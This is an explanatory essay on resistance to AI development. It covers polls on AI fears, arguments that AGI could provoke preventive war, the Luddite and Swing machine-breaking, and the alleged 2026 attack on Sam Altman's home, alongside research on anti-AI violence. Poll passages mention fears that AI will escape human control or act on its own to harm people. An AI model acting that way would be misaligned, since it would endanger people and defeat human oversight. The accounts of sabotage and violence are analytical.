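# Resistance to AI development by people who expect it to harm them, and how threatened states might escalate

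## Who expects to lose from AI, and why they might try to stop it

Resistance to the development of artificial intelligence (AI) is any attempt to slow, stop or redirect it by people who expect it to harm them. They include office workers who think AI will take their jobs, residents who do not want a data centre near their homes, and people who believe advanced AI will kill everyone. A government may also resist if it fears that a rival state's AI will end its country's independence. Most of this resistance is ordinary politics, but some has involved sabotage and violence, and between states it could involve war.

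### What people are afraid of

Much of the fear concerns AI more capable than today's. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive tasks, so one system could do the work of an accountant, a chemist and a programmer. Superintelligence means AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Some researchers expect superintelligence to follow soon after AGI, because AGI could itself do AI research, and each improvement would speed up the next. They call the runaway version of this process an intelligence explosion.

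Whoever controlled such a system might gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that its holder can impose its will on every rival, including nuclear powers, and keep that position. No state has ever had one. Even the United States could not dictate terms to the Soviet Union from 1945 to 1949, when it was the only country with atomic bombs.

The most common fear is of losing work to AI. People who lose their jobs to machines lose income and often status, and retraining helps only if there are other jobs that machines can't do. People who live near data centres, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI models, worry about noise, electricity bills, water and the loss of open land. Others fear being ruled by whoever controls the AI. Governments and companies have always depended on soldiers, officials and workers who could refuse orders, and replacing them with obedient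 machines would remove that check. Finally, some people expect AI to escape human control and wipe out humanity.

How far people might go to stop AI depends a good deal on which of these harms they expect. Money can, in principle, make up for lost wages or a noisy cooling plant. But nobody can compensate the victims of extinction, and a ruler whom no one can remove has no need to compensate anyone. People who expect losses of that kind have more reason to consider extreme measures and less reason to wait and see.

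### How many people expect harm

Polls give a fair idea of how common these fears are. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser, 2026) compared five US surveys with random samples. In all five, more people viewed AI negatively than positively, though the size of the gap depended on the wording of the question. In a Quinnipiac University poll from March 2026, 55% expected AI to do more harm than good, and 34% expected more good than harm. In June, Pew Research Center offered a middle answer, which 37% chose, while 52% were more concerned than excited and 9% were more excited than concerned.

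Americans are less pessimistic about AI's effect on themselves than about its effect on society. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reported an October poll in which 57% called AI bad for society, while 49% called it bad for themselves and 50% called it good. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *Americans and AI 2026*, asked 5,119 adults to look 20 years ahead, and 40% expected a negative effect on society while 31% expected one on themselves. So a fair number of people think AI will mostly hurt others. That probably reduces resistance, since few people risk prison over a harm they expect to escape. People who fear extinction are an exception, because the harm they fear would kill them and their families too.

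A large majority of Americans expect AI to reduce the number of jobs. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71% of US adults expect this over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 61% to 73%. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found that 79% expect fewer jobs within ten years.

For now, people in rich countries are more likely than people elsewhere to expect to lose from AI. TechSpot's *Most of the world expects AI to shrink the job market* (2026) summarised a Pew survey of 37 countries in which a median of 46% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs, 9% expected more and 25% were unsure. The share expecting fewer jobs reached 76% in South Korea and Australia, while in Nigeria slightly more people expected job gains than losses. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell,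 2026) reported a Gallup survey, also of 37 countries, in which optimism about AI in general outweighed concern overall, although worry was high in the West.

Fear for human survival is widespread, though poll results depend heavily on the wording of the question. Roser cites a September 2026 Quinnipiac poll in which 38% of Americans were very concerned, and another 35% somewhat concerned, that future AI could threaten human survival. People can easily say they are "somewhat concerned" about something that could happen. The October poll that ABC News reported used a stricter question, asking which outcomes carried a high risk, and 33% said human extinction did. More people saw a high risk of many jobs being eliminated (65%), people losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI (62%), and greater economic inequality (54%). The question about decisions comes closest to the fear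 of rule by others, but it is about dependence on AI. GZERO Media (2026) described a multi-country poll in which many people named scenarios of AI taking control as a major source of anxiety.

CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not halt it, even though most worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reported that 64% thought the pace was too fast. Across the 32 countries that Ipsos (2026) surveyed, people under 35 were both the most nervous about AI and the most excited about it.

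People's doubt that anyone will protect them may matter more for resistance. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67% of Americans had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively, and about six in ten were not confident that US companies would develop and use it responsibly. In Gallup's survey, only 27% trusted businesses even somewhat to do so.

### An old prediction of war

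The idea that such fears will end in bloodshed is older than the present AI industry. In *The 21st. Century Artilect*, the computer scientist Hugo de Garis (1990) predicted that engineers would probably be able to build brain-like computers within one or two generations, and that what to do about them would come to dominate global politics. In *The Artilect War*, he later named the two sides. "Cosmists" want to build "artilects", his word for artificial intellects trillions of trillions of times more capable than a human, and "Terrans" want to prevent it.

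The essay *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* argues that the dispute would turn violent because an artilect might one day decide to exterminate humanity. It predicts that Terrans unwilling to take that risk will, as a last resort, try to kill the Cosmists first, and that the Cosmists will anticipate this and arm themselves. Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* summarizes the forecast as a war in the second half of this century, probably fought with nanotechnological weapons, that may kill billions.

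This is only a scenario, but its idea that each side's preparations can give the other a reason to strike deserves to be taken seriously. It is harder to believe that the two sides would have armies, because builders and opponents of AI live in the same countries and often vote for the same parties. In Pew's June survey, 56% of Democrats and 49% of Republicans were more concerned than excited about AI, so concern does not divide neatly by party.

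### Why even obedient AI might provoke resistance

De Garis's Terrans fight because they fear extinction. *AGI deployment as an act of aggression*, a 2023 post on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, argues that people would still have a motive to fight even if AI posed no danger of extinction. The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, had just published an article in *Time* that raised the possibility of air strikes on data centres. The post suggests that people with no fear of runaway AI might also come to support such strikes.

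The argument begins with the risk that AGI goes wrong. A company that builds it is risking other people's lives, and promising them a share of the benefits does not make that acceptable. The post compares this to dragging a short-sighted stranger into an alley, drugging him and correcting his eyesight by laser. Even if the operation succeeds, he has grounds for complaint, because somebody else made the choice for him.

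Suppose next that the AGI is aligned, meaning that it does what its makers intend. It then has enormous power to advance its makers' values. Those makers might be an authoritarian state, a company with rules drafted around its profits, an ideologue, or a decent person with blind spots. The post allows for one good case, in which a well-meaning creator finds rules that satisfy everyone, but treats it as a lucky exception. Successful alignment is no comfort to people who do not share the makers' aims, and they may even fear it. A democracy would regard a world run by an autocracy's perfectly obedient AI as a catastrophe, and the autocracy would feel the same about a world run by a democracy's AI.

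The author concludes from this that people, institutions and states, some of them with nuclear weapons, may go to extremes to prevent even a well-behaved AGI. The author illustrates this with a thought experiment in which you are about to switch on your aligned AGI. All eight billion people file past you, and each hears a calm explanation of what will happen and receives a gun with which they may shoot you without consequences. The author guesses that you would be dead before the hundredth person reached you.

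That is plausible, but it proves less than it seems to. The story removes everything that normally holds people back, including the police, the risk of failure and the option of complaining to somebody instead. One willing shooter in a hundred is also enough to end it. The story does show that no technology, railways included, would ever get everyone's consent.

A commenter under the post made roughly this objection, writing that the basic argument applies equally to industrialisation, or to any technology that changes the world. Resisting industrialisation would probably have done more harm than good, even if it was in some sense an act of aggression. The commenter also argued that AGI doesn't have to serve a single master. If Google builds one that does only what Google wants, a competitor can sell one that does what the customer wants, and customers will prefer it. Finally, the commenter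 warned that treating any technological lead as a prelude to aggression would always provide a pretext for war.

The same commenter conceded that AGI differs from the steam engine in some ways. Normally a country that falls behind can adopt the new technology itself. But if it has good reason to think the AI is unsafe to put in charge of weapons or policing, it cannot catch up that way, and a reckless rival may gain an advantage that the country cannot defend against. Speed also matters, because the world gains little from having powerful AI a few months sooner, while laws and institutions struggle to adapt to a technology that transforms everything within a decade.

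In reply, the author narrowed the claim to a winner-takes-all intelligence explosion, or at least a world in which states believed one was coming. With slower progress the situation might be less dramatic, since even enemies do not usually launch deadly attacks just because the other side has become more productive. But the author also argued that AGI differs in principle from earlier tools, which amplified human beings and left the decisions to them. An army with rifles still depends on morale and can mutiny, whereas an army of aligned AGIs cannot. Industrial economies also needed educated workers and paying customers, which gave the powerful a selfish reason to let ordinary people prosper. AGI could remove that reason. The author preferred specialised AI that makes human workers better at their jobs without making them redundant, such as programs that predict protein shapes.

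The author is more convincing on mutiny and the value of human labour, but the commenter is more convincing on whether those points justify force. If several developers reach AGI at about the same time and sell access to it, people who dislike one system can buy another, or regulate them all. If one developer gets there far ahead of the others, those options may disappear. Nobody can be sure beforehand which will happen, and a state that wrongly believes its rival is about to win has the same motive to attack as one that is right.

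### From ballots to war

People who want to slow AI can try to do so legally by voting, lobbying, suing, striking, boycotting products, objecting to planning applications or refusing to work on projects. A photograph in Lippert's *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth* (2026) shows protesters outside OpenAI's London offices in February 2026. Pressure from employees can also affect a company's decisions. According to TechSpot, Meta cut 10% of its workforce and then dropped plans for a second round of cuts amid disappointing results from its AI and resistance from employees.

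Civil disobedience is breaking the law openly and usually without violence, as when protesters block an entrance and wait for the police. Sabotage is deliberately damaging or disrupting an AI project, whether physically, digitally or from inside. Violence against people ranges from assault to murder, and war is violence on the scale of states. These categories can overlap, since a fire set in a building thought to be empty may kill a night guard. They are still worth distinguishing, because a resident who speaks at a zoning hearing isn't responsible if a stranger with the same complaint turns to violence.

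Most opposition stays lawful. In a Quinnipiac poll, 38% of American adults said they were very concerned about human survival. That share represents roughly a hundred million people, and only a minute fraction of them have attacked anyone or anything. Researchers who study terrorism have long known that a grievance alone is a very poor predictor of violence.

Unlike private citizens, states can launch a preventive attack, which means attacking now because they expect to be weaker later. This differs from a pre-emptive attack, which a state makes because it thinks it is about to be attacked.

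The reasoning behind a preventive attack also applies to workers. A worker has bargaining power only while the employer still needs workers, just as a state can threaten a rival's AI project only until that project makes the state's weapons useless. Both expect a loss and see the time to prevent it running out. Both may also doubt that anyone will remedy the loss afterwards. Workers have courts and elections but may not trust them, while a state has no higher court that could force a superintelligent rival to keep a promise. This inability to enforce promises is the central problem in the formal theory of preventive war.

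The differences between lone attackers and states are just as important as the similarities. A lone attacker can damage a building or kill an executive, but other laboratories will carry on. A major power can disrupt a national AI programme through cyberattack or bombing. Governments also have intelligence agencies and advisers to test their fears, though these may misjudge the threat, while nobody has to check a lone attacker's beliefs. The lone attacker answers to a criminal court, but a government has to worry more about retaliation. If the rival has nuclear weapons, a mistake could kill millions of people who had no part in the decision.

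## Machine-breaking in England, 1811 to 1832

The best-documented attacks on machines by people who feared losing their work took place in England in the early 19th century. From 1811, textile workers calling themselves Luddites broke knitting frames, shearing frames and power looms. In 1830, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing riots. Unlike a lone attacker, most of these people acted in groups and had their neighbours' sympathy.

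The Luddites were mostly skilled workers who objected to particular machines that threatened their jobs and the standards of their craft. They had little in common with Theodore Kaczynski, the American who killed people with mail bombs because he opposed industrial society as a whole. History Today's *Yorkshire’s Luddites* points out that the cloth trade had been adopting new machinery since the watermill arrived in the 13th century. "Luddite" now means someone who hates new technology, an image that Randall (2006), in *‘Engines of Mischief’*, blames on Victorian enthusiasm for industry.

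### What the Luddites wanted

The movement began among the framework knitters of Nottinghamshire, who made stockings at home on frames that most of them rented. Hosiers, the merchants who gave out the work, paid by the piece. By 1811 the trade war with Napoleon had closed export markets and two bad harvests had raised food prices. Hosiers were cutting rates, and some were using "wide frames" to make stockings more cheaply.

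Knitters had long used the wide frame for other goods without complaint, but they objected to using it for stockings. A proper stocking came off the frame as a tube, while a wide frame produced a flat sheet that workers cut up and sewed into stockings. This took less skill, so hosiers could employ women and apprentices at lower rates. Knitters thought the cut-up stockings were shoddy and would ruin the trade's reputation. A charter from Charles II allowed the destruction of frames that made fraudulent goods, so knitters also thought these stockings were illegal and could believe they were enforcing the law when they broke the frames.

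In Yorkshire, the croppers, who finished woollen cloth with heavy hand shears, faced a worse threat because the shearing frame would eliminate their trade. They had relied on old statutes that restricted finishing machinery, but Parliament repealed these in 1809 after manufacturers campaigned against them. Cotton weavers in Lancashire and Cheshire tried to negotiate limits on steam-powered looms but failed.

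Randall shows that in Nottinghamshire bargaining and machine-breaking went together. On 11 March 1811 knitters marched into Nottingham to put their case to the hosiers, and later that day a crowd broke fifty frames in the nearby village of Arnold. After more attacks, the hosiers met on 26 March and recommended a return to the old prices for properly made stockings. The agreement seems to have held over the summer, then broke down in the autumn as trade got worse. The attacks resumed in November. The hosiers offered new terms, and the violence eased until it became clear that many firms would ignore those terms.

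The hosiers who signed had no power over those who didn't, and a firm that paid the agreed rate could lose business to one that paid less. Only a law could have bound them all. In 1812 the knitters petitioned for one, and a parliamentary committee examined their case, but the House of Lords rejected the bill in July. Attacks on frames had won concessions from employers, but the continuing violence also gave employers a good argument against the bill. In April two men had shot and wounded a hosier who reportedly told two women to take their complaint about a wage cut to Ned Ludd, the movement's mythical leader.

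### Raids, murder and the gallows

At the end of January 1812 the *Nottingham Journal* reported that Luddites had destroyed nearly 100 knitting frames in a week. They were selective about which frames they broke. When they forced their way into a hosier's house at Bulwell in November 1811, they smashed the wide frames and left the ordinary ones alone. They also wrecked his furniture, because the defenders had shot one of the Luddites dead.

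In Yorkshire, raids on small workshops worked well. By early April 1812, most of the small masters who had bought shearing frames, often reluctantly to keep up with bigger competitors, had dismantled them or seen them smashed. Large mills were harder to attack. William Cartwright had fortified his mill at Rawfolds and kept soldiers there every night. When a large party attacked it on 12 April, the defenders drove them off and mortally wounded two men.

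Luddites then tried to kill the owners. They shot at Cartwright on the road and missed, and later that month killed William Horsfall, another manufacturer with a fortified mill, as he rode home from market. The *Leeds Mercury* explained at the time that Horsfall's killers knew his premises were too well defended to attack. Protecting the machines had made their owners more likely targets, an early case of target substitution, in which violence shifts from well-guarded targets to easier ones that stand for the same grievance.

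Crowds were larger in Lancashire, where food riots broke out alongside the attacks on looms. Defenders at a mill in Middleton fatally wounded five people on 20 April. Four days later rioters burned down a mill at Westhoughton that held about 170 steam looms, causing a loss of more than £6,000. In Randall's account, defenders killed at least eight attackers across the three regions, and the Luddites killed one manufacturer.

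The government eventually deployed about 12,000 troops, more than Wellington had taken to Portugal in 1808. Frame-breaking already carried up to 14 years' transportation (forced exile to a penal colony), and in March 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime. Nottingham's town clerk had warned that this would backfire, because his informants would not give evidence that might hang a man. Randall agrees that the law was useless for getting convictions, but thinks that the threat of hanging, together with more troops, changed the mood in the East Midlands. In the first Nottinghamshire trials, which dealt with attacks that predated the law, the court transported two men for 14 years and three for seven. At York in January 1813, the government put more than 60 men on trial. Thirty went free, but others were transported or hanged, including three hanged for Horsfall's murder.

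### Captain Swing

The Swing riots began in Kent in August 1830 and spread to 45 counties, with more than 3,000 incidents in about two years. Labourers burned farm buildings, demanded higher wages, drove out the officials who administered poor relief and sent farmers threatening letters signed by an imaginary "Captain Swing". In the last five months of 1830 they attacked 514 threshing machines.

Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, provided up to half of a labourer's winter income when done by hand. Horse-powered machines made each worker about five times as productive, and water-powered ones about ten times, so work that had lasted months took weeks.

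Historians have offered many other explanations for the riots, including a bad harvest, Irish immigration, strained poor relief and news of revolutions in France and Belgium. Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tried to isolate the effect of threshing machines. There was no census of the machines, so they searched 118,758 newspaper issues from 1800 to July 1830 for advertisements that mentioned them, usually for the sale or lease of a farm, and added machines listed in official surveys of agriculture. They then compared the machines' locations with a database of riots across 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those with at least one.

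That gap alone doesn't prove that the machines caused riots. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided buying them, for instance, which would hide part of the effect. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil as a substitute for placing machines at random. Early machines could thresh only wheat at a profit, and English farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and fewer than half as many riots. Before 1830, when there were fewer machines, soil type had made no clear difference to unrest.

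Each recorded machine is associated with about 0.4 extra riots in a simple comparison, and with more than six using the soil method. The larger figure should not be read as the effect of a single machine. Only 36 of the 320 parishes where rioters attacked threshing machines had one advertised, so the records probably missed several machines for each one they included.

A sceptic could also object that wheat farming itself caused unrest, since it needed many workers at harvest and few in winter. In the working paper *Rage Against the Machines* (2017, revised 2019), Voth and Caprettini calculated that their result would lose statistical significance only if about three quarters of soil's effect on riots came through something other than machines. That seems unlikely, though records of unrest before 1830 are thin.

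The economic historian Joel Mokyr and colleagues think that fear of replacement by machines has been "greatly exaggerated" as a cause of both the Luddite and the Swing riots (quoted in *Rage against the machines*, a policy brief by Caprettini and Voth, 2018). Caprettini and Voth reply that the Swing rioters asked farmers to destroy their threshing machines and did it themselves when the farmers refused. The parish data support this reply, but they also show that a machine was rarely enough by itself to cause a riot, since almost three quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had none.

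The link between machines and riots was weaker where labourers had other means of support. In the half of parishes nearest to a manufacturing town, where people could leave for other work, the link was only a third as strong as in the more distant half. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which labourers used to keep a cow or a few sheep. Caprettini and Voth call these results suggestive, because they could not apply the soil method reliably to smaller groups of parishes. In an earlier brief, they tentatively add that the link was weaker where parishes gave more generous poor relief.

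### Did it slow the machines?

The historian Eric Hobsbawm thought the farm labourers were the most effective machine-breakers, and wrote in 1952 that threshing machines never returned on anything like the old scale. Voth and Caprettini tested this with newspaper advertisements from eight years between 1832 and 1853, counting both threshing machines and mowing machines, which also saved labour. They looked only at parishes within 35 km of an attack on a threshing machine, to compare places with similar farming. Parishes at an average distance from the attacks adopted 42% more machines than parishes that had suffered one. The riots also seem to have discouraged invention, since parishes at an average distance had a third more inventors with patents over the following decade.

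This is the best available evidence that machine-breaking worked, but it warrants some caution. The article published in 2020 omits these results. The counts are small, averaging about one advertised machine for every 16 parishes. Farmers in places where attacks had occurred may also have kept quiet about their machines. And comparing parishes cannot show how much the attacks delayed adoption across the country, because manufacturers may have sold their machines elsewhere.

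The Luddites had similar results. Yorkshire's small masters did not reinstall their shearing frames, and the owners of the Middleton mill announced that they would stop using their power looms. But other large mills kept using their machines, and the power loom spread. In Bolton, 1,500 of the 6,000 handloom weavers were out of work by 1826, when weavers across Lancashire again rioted against the looms.

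### Why the violence stopped

Historians disagree about whether reform or repression ended the machine-breaking. The case for reform rests partly on bargaining. Attacks in Nottinghamshire eased whenever the hosiers seemed ready to pay the agreed rates, and in 1830 many farmers conceded a minimum wage. Parliament had legalised trade unions in 1824, which gave workers another way to put pressure on employers. Some economic historians think the Swing riots helped bring about the Great Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, but not to farm labourers.

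The timing fits repression at least as well. After a slow start, the government sent the army against the Swing rioters, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, though the authorities did not carry out most of them. Voth and Caprettini attribute much of the calm to the return of farm work in the spring of 1831. Welfare reform is an especially poor explanation for the peace that followed, because the Poor Law of 1834 made relief harsher.

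The case that redress prevents riots is stronger than the case that it ends them. Machines led to fewer riots where labourers could find other work, and probably where they could count on decent relief. Voth, quoted by the American Economic Association, concludes that the more jobs technology destroys, the more a society needs a welfare system that compensates the losers. The evidence from 1830 gives this some support, but it can't show that compensation would calm people who are already rioting.

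### What carries over to AI

The English cases show that resistance can delay a technology locally, but AI is harder to delay this way. A threshing machine stood in the same village as the labourers it harmed, so they could reach it, and the farmer who owned it had to go on living among them. An AI model that replaces a translator in Nottingham may run on computers in another country, and its developer can keep copies in several places. Wrecking one building would not bring the translator's job back, and residents who lawfully block a data centre may only move it to another town.

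Buyers of AI are easier to pressure than its makers. The Swing rioters slowed the spread of threshing machines largely by making farmers afraid to own one, and the Luddites had most success with small masters who had never much wanted shearing frames. Employees today can press a hospital or a newspaper not to replace them with AI, using strikes and contracts rather than threats. A leading AI laboratory is more like Cartwright's mill, because it can pay for guards and its business depends on the machines.

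Moving to other work may also be harder this time. A labourer near Manchester could go into a factory, but if AI becomes able to do most kinds of office work at about the same time, a redundant accountant may find related occupations shrinking too. But most people who now fear for their jobs can vote, which farm labourers in 1830 could not, and rich countries spend far more on welfare than Georgian parishes did.

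Early calm does not prove that people have accepted a technology. Andrew Meikle invented the threshing machine in 1786 and farmers began buying it in larger numbers after 1810, but the great wave of riots came only in 1830, after a wet summer and a poor harvest.

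## The 2026 attack on Sam Altman's home, and violence by people who fear extinction

The Luddites and the Swing rioters attacked machines that were already taking their work, whereas people who fear extinction want to prevent a harm that has not happened yet and that nobody could undo. In April 2026 prosecutors in San Francisco charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old Texan, with trying to kill Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. He has pleaded not guilty, and in July 2026 the case was not close to trial.

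### What prosecutors allege

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026) alleges that Moreno-Gama travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman. According to police, he threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home at about 4 a.m. on 10 April and fled on foot. OPB's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) reported that it set an exterior gate on fire. Nobody was hurt. He then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, hit the glass doors with a chair, and said he had come to burn the place down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there.

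Officers say they found Moreno-Gama with kerosene, incendiary devices and a document headed "Your Last Warning". In it he allegedly called for the killing of AI companies' chief executives and investors, listed names and addresses, admitted trying to kill Altman and asked others to join him. It ended with a letter telling Altman that if he survived, he should take it as a sign from God to redeem himself. Prosecutors say Moreno-Gama emailed a version of the document to his former college in Texas the same day.

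The court documents also suggest a motive. Lozano and Oyekanmi (2026) reported that the suspect had written about AI's risk to humanity and "our impending extinction", and investigators recovered an online post in which he predicted that the race to build intelligent machines would probably end in human extinction. If these writings are his, the attack is a case of existential-risk grievance, meaning hostility to AI based on the belief that it will kill or disempower humanity. The letter's religious language suggests that he may have had other concerns too.

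Moreno-Gama faces federal and state prosecutions. The federal charges are attempted destruction of property with explosives, which carries between 5 and 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which carries up to 10. The US attorney, Craig Missakian, said his office would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed that Moreno-Gama meant to change public policy or coerce officials. Courthouse News' *Suspect accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's home* reported eight state charges, including two of attempted murder. The Next Web's *He carried a kill list of AI CEOs* (2026) gave the maximum sentence on the state charges as life in prison. Newsday (2026) reported that he pleaded not guilty to attempted murder and attempted arson on 5 May.

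Two days after the firebombing, San Francisco police arrested two other people on suspicion of negligently firing a gun, after someone allegedly shot towards the same property. That accusation is much less serious than attempted murder. Although the two incidents happened close together, they do not establish an organised campaign against Altman.

### The evidence on his mental health

Moreno-Gama's lawyers say he was mentally ill. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quoted his public defender, Diamond Ward, who called the case "a property crime at best". At a bail hearing in May, she said he had gone to community college, worked at a pizzeria and had no criminal record before his mental health declined. She said he had sought treatment for problems that included psychosis and had started seeing a psychiatrist in February.

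The prosecutor, Heather Trevisan, replied that Moreno-Gama had planned for weeks, renting a car and acquiring a gun, and that it was luck that nobody died. She also complained that the defence had blacked out most of a doctor's report. Judge Kenneth Wine accepted that Moreno-Gama might be seriously mentally ill, but judged him a danger to the public and kept him in custody.

Both sides could be right, since people with psychosis can plan, and their delusions often draw on the worries of people around them. The role of illness matters beyond his sentence because, if it was the main cause of the attack, the case is weak evidence of how other people who fear AI will behave.

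Police have also looked into whether he had help. *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (Maxwell, 2026) described a search for a young woman who had phoned his hotel two days before the attack to ask for a late checkout. The call alone is thin evidence of a conspiracy. A housekeeper later found a firearm in a room registered to him.

According to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026), the state court heard on 8 July that he had a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, in which a defendant receives treatment instead of standing trial. Ward said the defence was not pursuing diversion for now. She also said he had been in acute psychosis at the time of the alleged attack and was now receiving treatment. The judge set a preliminary hearing, which decides whether there is enough evidence for a trial,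 for 19 August.

### How grievances about AI might turn violent

Yannick Veilleux-Lepage, who studies terrorism at the Royal Military College of Canada, has given the fullest account of why AI might provoke political violence. He asks how AI changes the conditions in which people turn to terrorism, while most terrorism researchers who write about AI ask how terrorists could use it.

Veilleux-Lepage builds on Mauro Lubrano's *Stop the Machines*, a history of anti-tech extremism. The term covers violence against technology and the people who build it, as well as support for such violence. Lubrano distinguishes material grievances such as lost work, grievances about lost meaning and identity, and fears that technology threatens humanity or nature as a whole. He found these grievances and fears mainly among revolutionary anarchists, violent environmentalists and eco-fascists. Veilleux-Lepage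 expects AI to spread them much further, including to people who belong to no movement.

His own framework sorts the grievances by the part of life that AI disrupts. Some are about the economy, including who loses work, who gets rich, and whose town has to supply the electricity and water. Others are about the state, which may fail to regulate AI or may use it for surveillance and war. The rest are personal, such as loneliness, the loss of an occupation that gave someone an identity, or the death of a child who had confided in a chatbot. One grievance can lead to another. A worker who loses a job to software may blame the government for abandoning him, and then feel humiliated by the loss.

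The next step is what Veilleux-Lepage calls the accountability gap. When an algorithm rejects a claim for benefits, the people who designed it may have finished their work months earlier and never heard of the claimant, so nobody in particular decided to do the harm. He argues that people who can't find the person responsible will direct their anger at visible targets, such as a chief executive, a local politician or a data center.

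ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, while courts, regulators and retraining schemes take years to adapt, so people with a genuine complaint may find nowhere to take it. According to Veilleux-Lepage, the most consistent precondition for violence is the belief that legitimate channels are closed, and people can hold that belief even if it is false.

Finally, as the best-known executives hire more guards, Veilleux-Lepage expects attackers to turn to less protected people, as the Luddites did when they killed the Yorkshire mill owner William Horsfall. Academic researchers and local officials seldom have bodyguards. In the same week as the attack on Altman's home, somebody shot at the house of an Indianapolis councillor.

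The accountability gap explains the case of the refused benefits claim well, but it explains violence by people who fear extinction less well. Someone who thinks AI companies are about to cause human extinction can easily name the people responsible, because they are famous and give interviews about what they are building.

### Why he treats fear of extinction separately

Veilleux-Lepage places fear of extinction among the grievances about the state, because it rests on a belief that governments will not act. But he also distinguishes it from grievances over losses that have already happened, such as the wages a translator loses when made redundant, because extinction is a prediction. Whether someone who fears extinction turns to violence therefore depends on whether the warning seems credible and whether lawful ways of preventing the disaster seem to have run out.

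Motive may also affect the choice of target. A worker angry about losing a job might attack a symbol of that loss, while someone trying to prevent a future disaster has a reason to look for people or equipment whose loss would delay AI. The alleged list of executives and investors could fit either motive, since the people who control the money and the research are also the best-known people in the industry.

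He argues that grievance is necessary for this violence but not sufficient. He acknowledges that hundreds of millions of people have the grievances he describes, while fewer than a handful are accused of acting on them violently. If grievance directly caused violence, there would be far more of it. In his view, grievance makes it possible for the usual processes of radicalisation to work in a very small number of people.

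That is reasonable, but it means the framework predicts little and can't be used to identify the few dangerous people among all those who fear for human survival. Part of its historical support is also weak because it relies on the disputed view that reform ended machine-breaking in England. His cases come mainly from North America, Britain and western Europe, so he does not claim to know how the same grievances would develop in China or India.

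### Earlier attacks on scientists and executives

Theodore Kaczynski, known as the Unabomber, is the most famous precedent. His 16 bombs killed three people and injured 23 over 17 years. He targeted computer scientists, geneticists and airline executives as representatives of an industrial system that he thought was destroying human freedom. At a July 2026 panel covered by The National, Lubrano said that Kaczynski was more popular now than during his bombing campaign, and that young people who know little about his crimes routinely share quotations attributed to him.

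Unlike Ted Kaczynski, many people who fear extinction from AI don't oppose industry in general, and would keep vaccines, aeroplanes and most software. But they could share his conclusion that persuasion has failed. His bombs got his long essay against technology into the newspapers in 1995, but his brother recognised the ideas and style, which led to Kaczynski's arrest. The computer industry grew enormously during the years he was attacking it.

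A Mexican group, Individualistas Tendiendo a lo Salvaje (ITS, roughly "individualists tending towards the wild"), began targeting researchers in nanotechnology and computer science in 2011. It carried out 13 attacks on Mexican universities between 2011 and 2013 and claimed to have killed a biotechnology researcher. Like Kaczynski, it chose its victims for what they represented rather than for anything they had personally done. University scientists were also much easier targets than large companies.

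The animal-rights campaigns are more instructive, because intimidation sometimes worked. From the 1980s to the 2000s, groups such as the Animal Liberation Front and the Animal Rights Militia used letter bombs, incendiary devices and sustained harassment against people who experimented on animals. Some researchers gave up the work. The campaigners also pressured companies that did business with the laboratories, hoping to leave them without suppliers. They justified breaking the law by arguing that laws protecting a great wrong have no authority. Some gradually moved from damaging property to threatening families.

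So violence can drive individuals out of a field, as raids persuaded owners of small workshops in Yorkshire to give up their shearing frames. But violence did not end animal research. The largest AI companies would be harder to intimidate than a university biologist, since they can pay for protection and replace people who leave. The people most likely to give in are academics and junior staff, including some who work on making AI safer.

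The cases differ most in whether the attackers came out of a wider movement. Kaczynski did not, while the animal-rights extremists came out of a large and mostly lawful one whose members shared their moral view but not their methods. Fear of extinction from AI resembles the animal-rights case in that many people hold the belief, so the lawful groups' attitude to violence matters a good deal.

### How much violence there has been

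The known incidents are few and have no common cause. In September 2026 about ten people smashed windows and sprayed graffiti at the Montreal offices of Mila, Quebec's artificial intelligence institute. They also damaged the building of an AI company nearby. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that one slogan read "burn the data centers", and that police questioned a 25-year-old woman and released her without conditions.

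Wilkins connects the attack with anxiety about an AI doomsday, but someone angry about electricity bills could have used the same slogan. Mila is also a strange target for people who fear extinction, since its founder, Yoshua Bengio, is one of the best-known scientists warning of it, though the vandals may not have known or cared. They damaged property and, as far as police have said, hurt nobody, which makes the incident different in kind from an attempt to kill.

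The US Department of Justice has said that opposition to AI data centres was one of several motives behind a foiled plot against a mixed martial arts event at the White House in June. The Soufan Center (2026), which researches security threats, found that direct online threats against people seen as driving AI forward had increased, although threats to sabotage data centres were still the most common. Posting a threat takes little effort, and very few people who do so take any further action.

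The Counter Extremism Project's *Anti-Tech Extremism and the Data Center Challenge* warns against treating the two April incidents, the attack in San Francisco and the shooting in Indianapolis, as evidence of a movement, and notes that hostility to AI has no single ideology or organisation. By October, the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, had published McCabe's *Will AI Concerns Become a New Source of Terrorism?* (2026), which compares the record of anti-AI violence with the history of how new terrorist causes emerge.

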